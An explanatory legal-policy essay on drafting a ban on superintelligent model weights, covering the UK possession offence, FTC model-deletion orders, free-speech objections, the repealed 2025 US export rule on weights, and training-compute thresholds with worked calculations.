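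The English and German rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest, since Getty had conceded the point that GEMA set out to prove. The Munich court established what was in the weights by running the model, without requiring anyone to interpret individual numbers. A prosecutor enforcing a superintelligence ban could try to prove a dangerous capability in the same way. But a one-line request for song lyrics adds almost nothing to the model, whereas a test of superintelligence might need an elaborate scaffold and a lot of computing time. Defendants would then have a stronger version of Suno's argument, that the people who built the test had supplied much of the ability.

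### A possession offence for AI models

The UK Parliament has already written an offence that can apply to a file of weights. Under section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it will be a crime in England and Wales to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images or making them easier to create. It will also be a crime to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. The Act's term for it is a "CSA image-generator", and the maximum sentence is five years in prison.

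A "thing" need not be tangible, because the definition "includes a program, information in electronic form and a service". Weights are information in electronic form. "Program" covers software supplied with them, and "service" covers a model that people use through a website. The rules on importing copies in the Getty case would not have covered such a model. The phrase about making creation easier probably also covers a small add-on file that adapts an ordinary image model for this purpose.

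The prosecutor does not have to prove that the accused knew what the thing was. A person charged with possession or supply has a defence if they prove that they did not know, and had no cause to suspect, that it was an image-generator. This would weaken the incentive that the word "knowingly" gives laboratories to avoid testing, because a laboratory that skipped the tests might still have had cause to suspect what they would show. The disadvantage is that the accused carries the burden of proof. English courts sometimes soften such provisions by requiring the accused only to produce some evidence, and a sentence as long as the 20 years in the US bill would give them more reason to do so.

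Other defences and exemptions cover:

- people who received the thing unasked and did not keep it for an unreasonable time;
- work to prevent or investigate crime, and the functions of the intelligence services;
- the online safety functions of Ofcom, the communications regulator;
- internet companies that merely transmit data, or that store a user's file without knowing what it is and remove it promptly once they do.

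The last of these would matter a great deal under a weights ban, because a hosting company may hold millions of files it has never examined. Directors and managers who consent to or connive at their company's offence are also personally liable.

The words "made or adapted for use for" are the main limit of this precedent. The Lords considered a government amendment containing them in March 2026, and the Home Office minister, Lord Hanson, described the group of changes as minor drafting, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). The words tie the offence to the purpose for which someone made or adapted the thing. A general image model that a determined user could misuse is not obviously made for that use. A superintelligence ban cannot rely on purpose, because a laboratory could genuinely intend a superintelligent model for medical research, and the ban's sponsors would fear it just as much.

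The possession offence does not cover every harmful generator. Another section of the same Act, headed *Purported intimate image generators*, makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer such a tool, but not to possess one. Legislators evidently thought that banning possession as well needed its own justification.

Nobody has yet tested the main offence in court. The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, and the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) notes that only certain provisions came into force on 29 June. Section 72 needs separate commencement regulations from the Secretary of State. In late August the official legislation website still marked both it and the equivalent Scottish offence as "Prospective".

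### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has treated models as things that a company can be made to destroy. The agency enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. When the FTC finds that a company trained a model on data it obtained unlawfully, the agency may demand that the company delete the model as well as the data, so that the company does not keep the benefit of its wrongdoing. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement.

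The FTC's 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that harvested Facebook users' data, covered algorithms and equations derived from that data. The best-known example is the 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo-storage app company that had used some customers' pictures to develop facial recognition technology. Everalbum had to delete any models or algorithms "developed in whole or in part" with users' biometric information and confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. A 2022 settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, imposed a similar duty for children's data from a weight-loss app. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete its facial recognition models and to tell outside companies to delete theirs.

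These orders define the models they cover by origin, which makes them harder to evade than orders that list exact weight values, because a model that the company has fine-tuned or compressed was still developed in part with the unlawful data. A ban could likewise cover any weights derived from a prohibited set. But it could not use unlawful data as its test of illegality, because a developer might train a superintelligent model entirely on lawfully bought data.

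The orders are also weaker precedents than they look. Most came from settlements, and Cambridge Analytica did not contest its case, so courts have rarely had to decide how far the FTC's power extends. The models were narrow commercial tools worth far less than a frontier model, whose owner would have strong reason to litigate. An order also binds only the company it names, and the reliability of a sworn statement depends on the person who signs it. Whether anyone can verify that every copy has been deleted is a separate technical question.

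### Whether weights are protected speech

In the United States, a ban on weights would face a constitutional challenge. The First Amendment protects the publication of information, and a file of weights is information. Developers of open-weight models could argue that a law against sharing the file is a law against publishing.

They would rely on two cases about encryption. In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export encryption software, and it treated posting the code online as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had written an encryption program called Snuffle as a graduate student, sued for the right to publish it. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code (the form of a program that people write and read) to explain ideas to one another, and that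 the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion over whether they could do so. But the court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case with more judges, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

*Junger v. Daley* therefore carries more legal weight. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The main reply to the objection comes from the same judgment. The court applied a more lenient test because source code also makes a computer do something. Under this test, a law may incidentally restrict expression if it serves an important public interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricts no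 more expression than necessary.

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court used similar reasoning to uphold an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. It accepted that the program was speech but found that the law targeted what the program did.

Weights are further from ordinary speech than either kind of code, since nobody writes them and hardly anyone can read them. Those who defend weights as speech can answer that researchers publish them so that others can study and build on them, which is how a good deal of AI research is done. No appeals court appears to have settled whether weights are protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, declined at an early stage of the case to treat even a chatbot's words as protected speech, but the ruling did not address weights.

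A ban based on general capability would probably have a good chance under the *Junger* test. The government would be restricting weights because of what they enable a computer to do, and preventing a catastrophe is plainly an important interest. The government would have more trouble showing that the ban restricted no more than necessary, because challengers would propose secure storage or a rule against running the model as alternatives. It could reply that it cannot recall a file once thousands of people have downloaded it.

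Some parts of the 2026 US bill are more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. One of its precursor capabilities is helping people to make weapons, which a model can do in text alone. Challengers could argue that the government is banning the model because of the information it conveys, which would invite much stricter review. The bill also requires approval before each release, which resembles the licensing scheme that troubled the *Bernstein* panel. It would be easier to defend if it included fixed criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right to go to court.

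### A definite object that someone can possess

A ban can cover weights even if they are intangible. The Getty judgment treats an electronic record as an article because of the statute's purpose, and the image-generator offence reaches the same result through an express definition. Drafters of a criminal law should prefer an express definition, because a defendant facing prison can fairly object if a judge extends an old word to a new kind of object.

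A prohibition on trained weights needs a workable account of possession. English criminal law has one for illegal images. In *R v Porter* (2006), the Court of Appeal held that a man no longer possessed indecent pictures he had deleted from his computer if he could not retrieve them himself, even though specialist software could still recover them. Control over a file therefore matters more than the physical presence of its data. Applied to weights, this test would cover a developer that can open its checkpoint on a rented server in another country, but not a customer who can only send the model questions.

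Two people can control identical copies of the weights at the same time, which is impossible with a single gun or bag of powder. This causes little trouble for criminal liability, since each person possesses a banned file. But it limits what a seizure achieves, because taking one copy leaves the other intact.

The illustrative clause in the previous section could therefore refer to "a set of trained weights stored in electronic form in any medium". Those words would cover a drive in a safe, a rented cloud account and the memory of a running server, but not the numbers in the abstract. A court could not determine from them which sets of weights are illegal. The US export rule of January 2025 used a training compute threshold to define which weights it covered.

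## The 2025 US export rule on model weights

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added model weights to the US Commerce Control List, a catalogue of goods, software and technology that may need an export licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, published the rule on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. Most of the rule dealt with advanced chips, and a shorter part covered weights under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. The bureau never enforced that entry and deleted it in November 2026, but no bill or treaty discussed so far defines weights in as much detail.

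### What ECCN 4E091 covered

In the preamble to the rule, the bureau describes ECCN 4E091 as a control on the "parameters" of AI models trained with 10^26 or more operations. A parameter is "any value learned during training", such as a weight (a number the network multiplies by) or a bias (a number it adds). The definition covers only the contents of the weights file, not the architecture, the serving software or any tools.

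"Operations" include any later training, such as fine-tuning, but not collecting and curating data. The entry therefore applies to each checkpoint separately. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. Neither stage reaches the threshold alone, but together they come to 1.1 × 10^26, so the entry covers the final weights but not the checkpoint from the end of pre-training. A prohibition could use the same method to separate a model's lawful checkpoints from its unlawful ones.

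The rule also covers altered copies, at least for weights made abroad. Under a note to its provisions on foreign products, ECCN 4E091 still covers weights after further training, and the bureau counts fine-tuning and quantization (storing the numbers at lower precision) as further training. It is less clear whether the rule covers distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model has its own count of operations, which may be far below 10^26, and a developer could argue that generating text with the larger model was only data collection.

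### The exemptions for open and weaker models

ECCN 4E091 did not cover published weights, however much computation was used to train them. The bureau excluded them because, as of January 2025, it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. It also thought the benefits of open weights, for example to safety researchers and small companies that build translation software, outweighed their risks for the time being.

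Under the exclusion, a developer who could not get a licence to send a file to one foreign company could lawfully post the same file online for everyone, including that company. Export law generally does not control published information, and here the exclusion also spared the bureau a dispute over whether weights are protected speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends that any licensing scheme include First Amendment protections whether or not weights count as speech. A superintelligence ban could not copy the exclusion, because publishing banned weights would then make them legal. As Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so publication would also be the hardest act to undo.

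A second exemption covered closed models that were no better than what anyone could already download. Let T be the number of operations used to train a closed model. Let N be the number needed to train a model as capable, on a combination of widely used benchmarks, as the most advanced published one. The entry covered the closed model only if

T ≥ max(10^26, N)

If matching the best open model took 5 × 10^25 operations, the threshold stayed at 10^26. If a stronger open model appeared that took 3 × 10^26 operations to match, the threshold rose to that figure, and a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 was no longer controlled. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg confirms that closed models weaker than the best open model were exempt even above 10^26 operations. An exporter could ask the bureau to classify its model or classify the model itself, using guidance on the bureau's website or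 a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy.

The bureau reasoned that nobody has a motive to steal a closed model when a better one is free. That makes sense for a rule against diversion (the movement of an export to a forbidden user), but if a ban used the same reasoning, each stronger open release would raise the limit for everyone else.

The exemption is also imprecise, because the bureau describes it in two ways. One description covers closed models "less powerful" than the best open one, and the other covers those trained with fewer operations than N. The two can cover different models, because N depends on whose training methods one assumes, and the bureau noted that closed developers had private techniques that got more out of the same computation. A closed model trained with such techniques using 2 × 10^26 operations might outperform an open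 model that took 3 × 10^26 to train by public methods. It would then be exempt under the second description but not the first.

Under a separate allowance, developers could train open weights further and keep the result private without bringing it under ECCN 4E091, as long as the additional operations did not exceed 25 per cent of N, or 2 × 10^25 if N was below 8 × 10^25. With N at 4 × 10^26, the allowance would have been 10^26 operations, equal to the basic threshold for a whole model. A company could have used that much computation to improve the best open model considerably, then exported the result without a licence.

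### Following one model across borders

Where neither exemption applied, the rule required a licence to export weights to any country, to re-export them from one foreign country to another, or to transfer them within a foreign country. For most destinations the bureau would review applications under a presumption of denial, which means that it refuses unless the applicant gives it a good reason not to. It listed 18 foreign destinations that it trusted more: twelve European countries, including the UK, together with Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan. (In one passage of the preamble the bureau applies the presumption of denial to every application, and in another it presumes approval for the listed places.)

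An exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization removed the licence requirement in many of the less risky cases. It covered companies in the listed places and companies headquartered there that operated elsewhere, except in Macau or the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. The recipient also needed to have certain security measures in place.

Suppose a Californian company trains a closed model in the United States with 3 × 10^26 operations, and no open model comes close. Poland is a useful test case because it is a US ally but is not on the list.

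| What the company does | Whether it needed a licence under the 2025 rule |
|---|---|
| Trains the model and stores the weights in the United States | No, because it exports nothing |
| Copies the weights to a British company's data centre in the UK | No, if the exception's security conditions are met |
| Copies them to its own data centre in Poland | No, if the exception's security conditions are met |
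| Gives a copy to a Polish company in Poland | Yes, with a presumption of denial |
| Copies them to its own data centre in China | Yes, with a presumption of denial |
| Lets customers in Poland use the model through an online service | No, since the rule added no restriction on such access |

The first and last rows matter most for a prohibition. The rule let the company create and keep the weights, and it let people abroad use the model without holding the file. The bureau allowed remote use because customers of an online service cannot easily strip out the developer's safeguards, and because it hoped to spread the benefits of AI while keeping the files in secure places. A ban modelled on the rule would still allow remote use.

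Under US export law, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. The rule also exempted deemed exports to employees of companies headquartered in the United States or a listed country, so the Californian company could have let a Chinese engineer work on the weights in its own offices.

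### Weights made abroad and the duties of cloud providers

The bureau also claimed authority over weights that had never been in the United States, through a foreign direct product rule. Rules of this kind cover goods that a foreign factory makes with American technology. This one treated a data centre as the factory and the weights as its product. If a data centre outside the United States used chips or servers on certain control lists, the closed weights it produced above the threshold came under US export law wherever they were.

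A Polish company that trained such a model in Warsaw on controlled chips would therefore have needed to check whether it required an American licence before sending the weights to Brazil. Finishing the training on uncontrolled hardware would not have exempted the weights. The bureau believed that nobody could train a model on this scale without advanced chips, and it had found that many foreign developers were using chips made with US technology. However, the provision would not have covered a developer with enough chips made without that technology.

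The bureau gave cloud companies a warning instead of a new licence requirement. It publishes "red flags", circumstances that should make an exporter ask questions, and it added one for American providers that rent out computing power. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* reproduces the text. The red flag applied when a provider helped to train a model covered by ECCN 4E091 for a customer headquartered outside the trusted countries. The bureau saw a substantial risk that such weights would leave the country "due to their digital nature". The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the model, and if so either apply for any necessary licence or tell the customer to do so. A provider that went ahead regardless might have aided and abetted a violation if the customer then exported the weights without a licence.

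The red flag was the closest the rule came to regulating the creation of weights. It required cloud providers, which could see how much computing power a customer was renting, to pay attention before training finished. But the customer could still train the model and keep it in the United States. A ban on creation could put the same duty on cloud providers and also require them to refuse the work.

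### Why the bureau chose weights

The bureau regarded weights as the hardest part of a model for others to replace. Developers often publish their architectures, and a competitor can work out much of the rest by reverse engineering. But all of that is useless without trained weights, and training new ones takes thousands of advanced chips and several months or more. Controls on chips and weights therefore supported each other, making it hard for an adversary either to train a model or to obtain one that somebody else had trained.

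The bureau was also worried that anyone with direct access to the weights could more easily remove a model's safeguards. Developers usually try to stop their products from helping with nuclear, chemical, biological or cyber weapons. The bureau gave the example of a terrorist organisation that acquired the weights of an advanced model and might then have all the model's capabilities permanently. Ordinary computers can store and copy the file, so a single diversion would be difficult to contain.

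The bureau used training compute to measure danger, calling it "a reasonable proxy" for performance and promising to consider better measures as they became available. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations partly because weights from smaller training runs were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered comparable models, so requiring licences to export those weights would have achieved little.

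The argument that a model is useless without its weights also applies to a superintelligence ban. The argument from scarcity is weaker, because it holds only while the chips are hard to get. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how companies headquartered in China, unable to buy the most advanced American chips, could apparently rent time on them in neighbouring countries. Kimi K3 also came from a Chinese developer, and an adversary who can train a comparable model has less need to steal one.

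The ease of copying supports a ban on creating weights better than it supports a licence for moving them. If one leak can make a file permanently available, export control comes late because the file already exists. The bureau was mainly concerned about people misusing a model, so it could treat a file in a well-guarded American data centre as safe. Supporters of a superintelligence ban fear that the model itself may escape human control, a danger that guarding the data centre does not remove.

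### From non-enforcement to repeal

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters had until 15 May to comply, and a further eight months for some of the security conditions. On 13 May, two days before the main deadline, the Commerce Department under President Trump announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, an alert from the law firm Akin Gump, reports that Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave the order to enforcement officials. Exporters were therefore never required to comply with ECCN 4E091 while the bureau was prepared to enforce it.

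The Commerce Department's announcement of the rescission did not repeal the rule, which stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for 18 months. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the rule's status in May 2026. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO noted that one version of the press release described the rescission as "announced" and another as "initiated". The department explained that it had only begun the process, and GAO knew of no formal step it had taken since. GAO concluded that the rule remained legally in effect. It also found that the decision not to enforce the export rule was a rule in its own right, which the department should have submitted to Congress under the Congressional Review Act.

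The law firm Pillsbury warned after the decision that the rule still applied "without a legally valid action to exempt compliance". An American developer that gave controlled weights to a Polish company that summer would have broken the rule, even though the responsible agency had publicly promised not to enforce it.

The formal repeal came on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* confirms that a new rule on remote access to advanced chips formalises the rescission announced the year before. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the new rule removes the entry for weights (ECCN 4E091), the foreign direct product rule for weights, and the Artificial Intelligence Authorization exception. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access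 and Advanced* (2026) agrees that the entry for weights is gone, and adds that the bureau kept parts of the 2025 rule that concern chips, including the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for chips.

As of December 2026, the United States has no export category for model weights. Some transfers may still need a licence, depending on who receives the item, what they will use it for and whether their country is under embargo. The bureau pointed exporters to these controls in 2025, and reports of the repeal do not suggest that it abolished them. The controls do not distinguish the weights of the most powerful model in the world from much less dangerous software.

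### The return to chips

The new rule regulates hardware and foreign companies' remote use of it. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the limit equals the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips.

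The new rule affects models only indirectly, because the licences it requires are for chips. According to Holland & Knight, an exporter can also need a licence when it has reason to know that a data centre's customer is training models for a Chinese company or supplying models to one. If that customer already had the weights and servers and needed no new hardware, the bureau would have little to refuse under this requirement.

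Even so, the bureau has moved towards regulating use. It had previously advised that the export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice and questions whether the bureau has the statutory authority to go further, since the bureau had supported a bill that would have granted such authority but has not become law. A legislature that wants to control how people use weights, as well as where they send them, should say so expressly.

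The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the new rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), refers to "super intelligence (SI) chips" where the agency had written about AI in 2025. The label does not imply greater-than-human ability. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which it defines as "SI tools" that rank or suggest products and content, so the term covers software that recommends products in an online shop. A ban that used the word without defining it could easily confuse defendants and regulators.

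### How far the precedent goes

ECCN 4E091 shows that officials can define model weights separately from the system around them, cover fine-tuned copies and set a numerical threshold. Supporters of a weights ban can fairly cite the rule against the claim that weights are too vague to define in law.

The rule is much weaker support for making weights illegal, because it governed only transfers and presumed lawful ownership. If the bureau had refused a company permission to send weights to Poland, the company would have lost a sale or a partner but kept the weights. An exemption that moved with a benchmark average would also be hard to defend in a criminal case.

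The rule was also never tested in a dispute. Nobody had to prove in an enforcement case how many operations a developer had used or whether a closed model was better than the best open one, and nobody had to decide whether a distilled model counted. A prohibition would immediately raise the questions about operation counts and distilled models.

The repeal does not show that the definition failed, either. The Commerce Department called the policies behind the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive", and Morrison Foerster attributes the repeal to protests from industry and US partners and allies over the whole framework, which restricted chips as well as weights. But a new administration stopped the control with a press release. Congress could make a prohibition more durable by putting it in a statute, which only Congress can repeal, though a future government might still decline to prosecute.

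A drafter of the illustrative clause on "a set of trained weights stored in electronic form in any medium" could take the definition of parameters from ECCN 4E091 and add the words "including any copy altered by further training or stored at lower precision". The drafter would have to remove both exemptions. The clause would then need its own test of which weights are illegal. The bureau's test was a count of training operations.

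## Training compute as the test for banned weights

Counting training operations bases the legal test on a past event, the training run, instead of on intelligence. The run took place on particular processors between particular dates, and the developer has bills and logs for it. A drafter could add the count to the illustrative clause in a few words, so that the ban covered "a set of trained weights produced with more than 10^26 operations". How well this would pick out the right weights depends on how closely the number of operations tracks what a model can do.

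### How to count the operations

When a network processes one token, it uses each weight for about one multiplication and one addition. A forward pass, in which the network produces its prediction, therefore takes about 2N operations if the network has N parameters. Training also needs a backward pass, in which the software works out how to adjust each weight. This costs about twice as much, because for every weight the software does one multiplication and addition to pass the error back to the previous layer and another to find the adjustment itself. The total is 2N + 4N = 6N operations per token. Over D training tokens, the training compute C is

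C ≈ 6 × N × D

A model with 10^12 parameters trained on 1.7 × 10^13 tokens (17 trillion) would need

C ≈ 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 1.02 × 10^26 operations

which is just above the threshold in ECCN 4E091 and in California's SB 53. By the same formula, the small Japanese model LLM-jp-4 took about 5.4 × 10^23, or roughly half of 1 per cent of that amount.

The formula leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. This usually makes little difference. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, compares the formula with a fuller calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and the fuller calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25.

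Many large models, including Kimi K3, use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models N must be the number of active parameters, since the rest are not used in the arithmetic. If the trillion-parameter model in the example used 5 × 10^10 parameters per token, its training would take 5.1 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the first figure. Its weights would then be legal, even though the file would be the same size as the illegal one.

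An inspector can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of processors by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The H100, a common Nvidia training chip, can do about 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 25,000 of them reach 10^26 operations in about 94 days. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on models with enough published detail and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They suggest that developers report both, so that the regulator can spot an error or a false report from a large gap between them.

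Even a developer who counts training compute honestly can only estimate it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30 per cent. If the reported figure is 9 × 10^25, the true one could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^25 to 1.17 × 10^26. That tolerance is reasonable for deciding who must file documents, but a criminal court could not convict on such an imprecise figure. Prosecutors would have to limit their cases to training runs well above the limit, or the statute would have to prescribe one counting method and make its result decisive.

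The statute should also define what counts as an operation. The EU AI Act refers to floating-point operations, which are arithmetic on numbers with a decimal part. Erben and colleagues describe experimental networks that replace most of this arithmetic with much simpler binary operations and additions. A developer could train such a network and argue that the limit did not apply. The 2026 US bill avoids this problem by counting integer operations as well.

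### What the count must include

The formula covers one training pass over a known quantity of text. Developers now do much more than that, and the rules they use to count compute can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. The Commission and the researchers who advised it agree on most, but not all, of what should be counted.

| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
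|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Include | Include |
| Attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning | Include, under a general rule on whatever adds to capability | Include, if they depend on the model's current state |
| Synthetic data the developer keeps private | Include, with discarded samples | Exclude, if other training runs could reuse it |
| Synthetic data anyone can obtain | Exclude | Exclude |
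| Failed experiments | Exclude | Exclude |
| Training of a parent model used in distillation | Exclude | Exclude, but include the cost of running the parent |

The simple formula can be badly wrong for reinforcement learning, because the model has to produce attempts before it can learn from them. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. According to Erben and colleagues, choosing a single move during training took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations and learning from it took about 10^11. Counting only the operations used to update the weights would have missed more than 99 per cent of the total. Language models have so far been much less extreme, but one estimate is that about a fifth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, came after pre-training.

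Synthetic data is text generated by one model to train another. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the European Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100, since the developer could not have picked the ten without the rest. It leaves out the compute for publicly accessible synthetic data, because nobody can reliably tell such data from other public text. A developer near the limit could therefore publish its synthetic data to avoid counting that compute. Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute for all reusable data, which they regard as a separate product that keeps its value for other models. ECCN 4E091 also excluded the collection and curation of data. This exclusion would be risky in a ban, because developers could move compute-intensive work from training into data preparation.

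When counting the compute used to train a model, the European Commission excludes experiments that improve the model only through the lessons people learn from them. This makes sense for measuring how much computation went into a product, but a ban on weights also has to deal with the weights that failed runs produce. Suppose a company abandons a run after 1.2 × 10^26 operations because the model performs poorly. Those operations do not count towards the next model, but the abandoned checkpoint is still on a disk, and it is illegal under a pure compute test.

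Developers can also assemble a model from existing ones. Erben and colleagues ask whether ten models of 10^25 operations each, joined as the experts of one large model, should count as 10^26. They recommend counting only the largest component, arguing that joining models seldom creates new abilities, but admit that a developer could use this rule to hide operations. The European Commission includes the compute used to produce the weights that go into a combined model. The Commission's rule is safer for a prohibition, as long as any base model the components share counts only once.

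### Acting before the weights exist

The main advantage of compute as a test is that a developer knows the figure before training starts. The developer must first reserve processors, choose the number of parameters and gather the training text, and those decisions fix the compute within fairly narrow limits. Developers have no comparable forecast of what the finished model will be able to do.

According to Erben and colleagues, a developer has only a rough idea of a model's size three to twelve months before training, when it is planning data centres. It settles the design one to three months before training, then runs small trials to check how performance improves with scale. In the last days or weeks, it commits the processors to the final run, which typically lasts two to six months. The researchers regard this commitment as the best moment to notify a regulator. They are less certain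 how much warning that gives, and their estimates range from a few days to four weeks before training begins.

A prohibition could do more at that point than require a notice. The legislature could make it an offence to begin a run planned to exceed the compute limit, and a court could order the company to stop while the weights were still close to random. The prosecutor would rely on purchase orders, chip reservations and the training plan.

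Early action matters more for superintelligence than for most dangerous products, because every test of the finished weights carries some of the danger the law is meant to prevent.

The limit falls at an arbitrary point in the training run. In the worked example, the trillion-parameter model passes 10^26 operations after about 98 per cent of its training, roughly two days before the end on the 25,000 chips described above. The checkpoint from three days before the end would be lawful and almost as capable as the final one. Speed limits are also arbitrary, and drivers accept them because everyone can see the number. A developer can likewise see the compute limit and stay below it, but the law should not treat the final checkpoint as more dangerous than the earlier one.

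Early action also becomes harder if developers stop training in distinct runs. Erben and colleagues expect that some may update a model continuously, adding training operations over years without ever making a single decision to commit resources. They suggest requiring developers to give notice once they commit to a programme that they expect to exceed the compute threshold within a set period. Large-scale post-training of an existing model also shortens the warning, because the developer already has the architecture and needs fewer preliminary trials.

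### How well compute predicts capability

Erben and colleagues point to data on 231 language models, in which those trained with more compute, measured in operations, were better at predicting the next token. Compute is less closely tied to useful abilities. It predicts a model's average score over many tests fairly well, but predicts its score on any particular task poorly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI training, calls training compute "a useful proxy" for capability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that capability is itself an imperfect guide to risk, so compute is a "very imperfect" one.

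Training compute is an imperfect measure of a model's capability. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, took about 6.4 × 10^25 operations to train, though it rates the estimate as low-precision. GPT-5 followed in August and was clearly the stronger model, yet outside analysts concluded that it had probably used less training compute, because OpenAI had relied more on reinforcement learning and less on a very large pre-training run. OpenAI has not published a figure for either model. If the analysts are right, a compute limit set between the two would have banned GPT-4.5 but allowed GPT-5.

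The existing thresholds also cover many models that nobody considers superintelligent. Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models, up to mid-2025, that it believed had taken at least 10^25 operations to train, and another 22 that it could not rule out. Llama 3.1 405B is one of the 33, and Meta has published its weights, so a possession offence set at 10^25 would criminalise anyone who kept a downloaded copy. A threshold of 10^26 would still cover Grok-3, a chatbot that xAI released in February 2025, which Epoch estimates took 4.6 × 10^26 operations.

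The number of models above the lower compute threshold will keep growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, puts it at between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Projections by Erben and colleagues for dates up to August 2026 range from 25 models to 2,007, so a regulator's future workload is very hard to predict.

Much of this evidence is weaker than it appears. Epoch AI rates its compute estimates as high-precision for only nine of the 33 models on its list. For several of the others, it estimated the compute that would normally produce the model's benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. These estimates also cannot be used as evidence that compute predicts capability, because they are calculated on the assumption that it does.

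There is even less public information about the closed frontier models of 2026. Epoch's list does not include them, and their developers do not appear to have published training compute totals, so claims that these models fall above or below a proposed limit are largely guesses. Legislators choosing a limit today therefore cannot check it against the most capable models in use. This is not an argument against a compute test in principle, since a regulator with legal powers could demand the training logs.

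### How fast a fixed limit loses its meaning

Researchers keep finding better architectures, data and training methods that let them train an equally capable model with fewer operations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that estimated this gain at two to six times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many models' test results into one capability scale and compares their scores with their training compute. Its central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year. For frontier models, the estimate rises to about ninefold, with a range of three to forty.

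If the compute needed to match a given model falls by a factor of g each year, matching a 10^26 model after t years takes 10^26 / g^t. The table applies this formula to the published rates.

| Yearly gain | Operations needed after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 9 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
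| 40 times | 2.5 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^22 |

At a threefold annual gain, a developer could match the banned model after two years with 1.1 × 10^25 operations, about a ninth of the limit. At sixfold, it would need only 2.8 × 10^24, which 1,000 H100 chips running at half speed could do in a little over two months. Inspectors would then have to find an installation of 1,000 chips instead of 25,000. The fortyfold row shows how wide the published range is. At that rate, matching the banned model would take only as much compute as training a model with 4 billion parameters, but such a rate is unlikely to last.

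Two findings suggest that the middle rows may be too steep for small developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the past decade's gains to one change, the move from an older kind of network called the LSTM to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. At 2023 computing levels, this change accounted for 72 per cent of the improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from a change in how developers balanced network size against training text. Progress of this kind comes in jumps, so an average yearly rate is a poor basis for a schedule.

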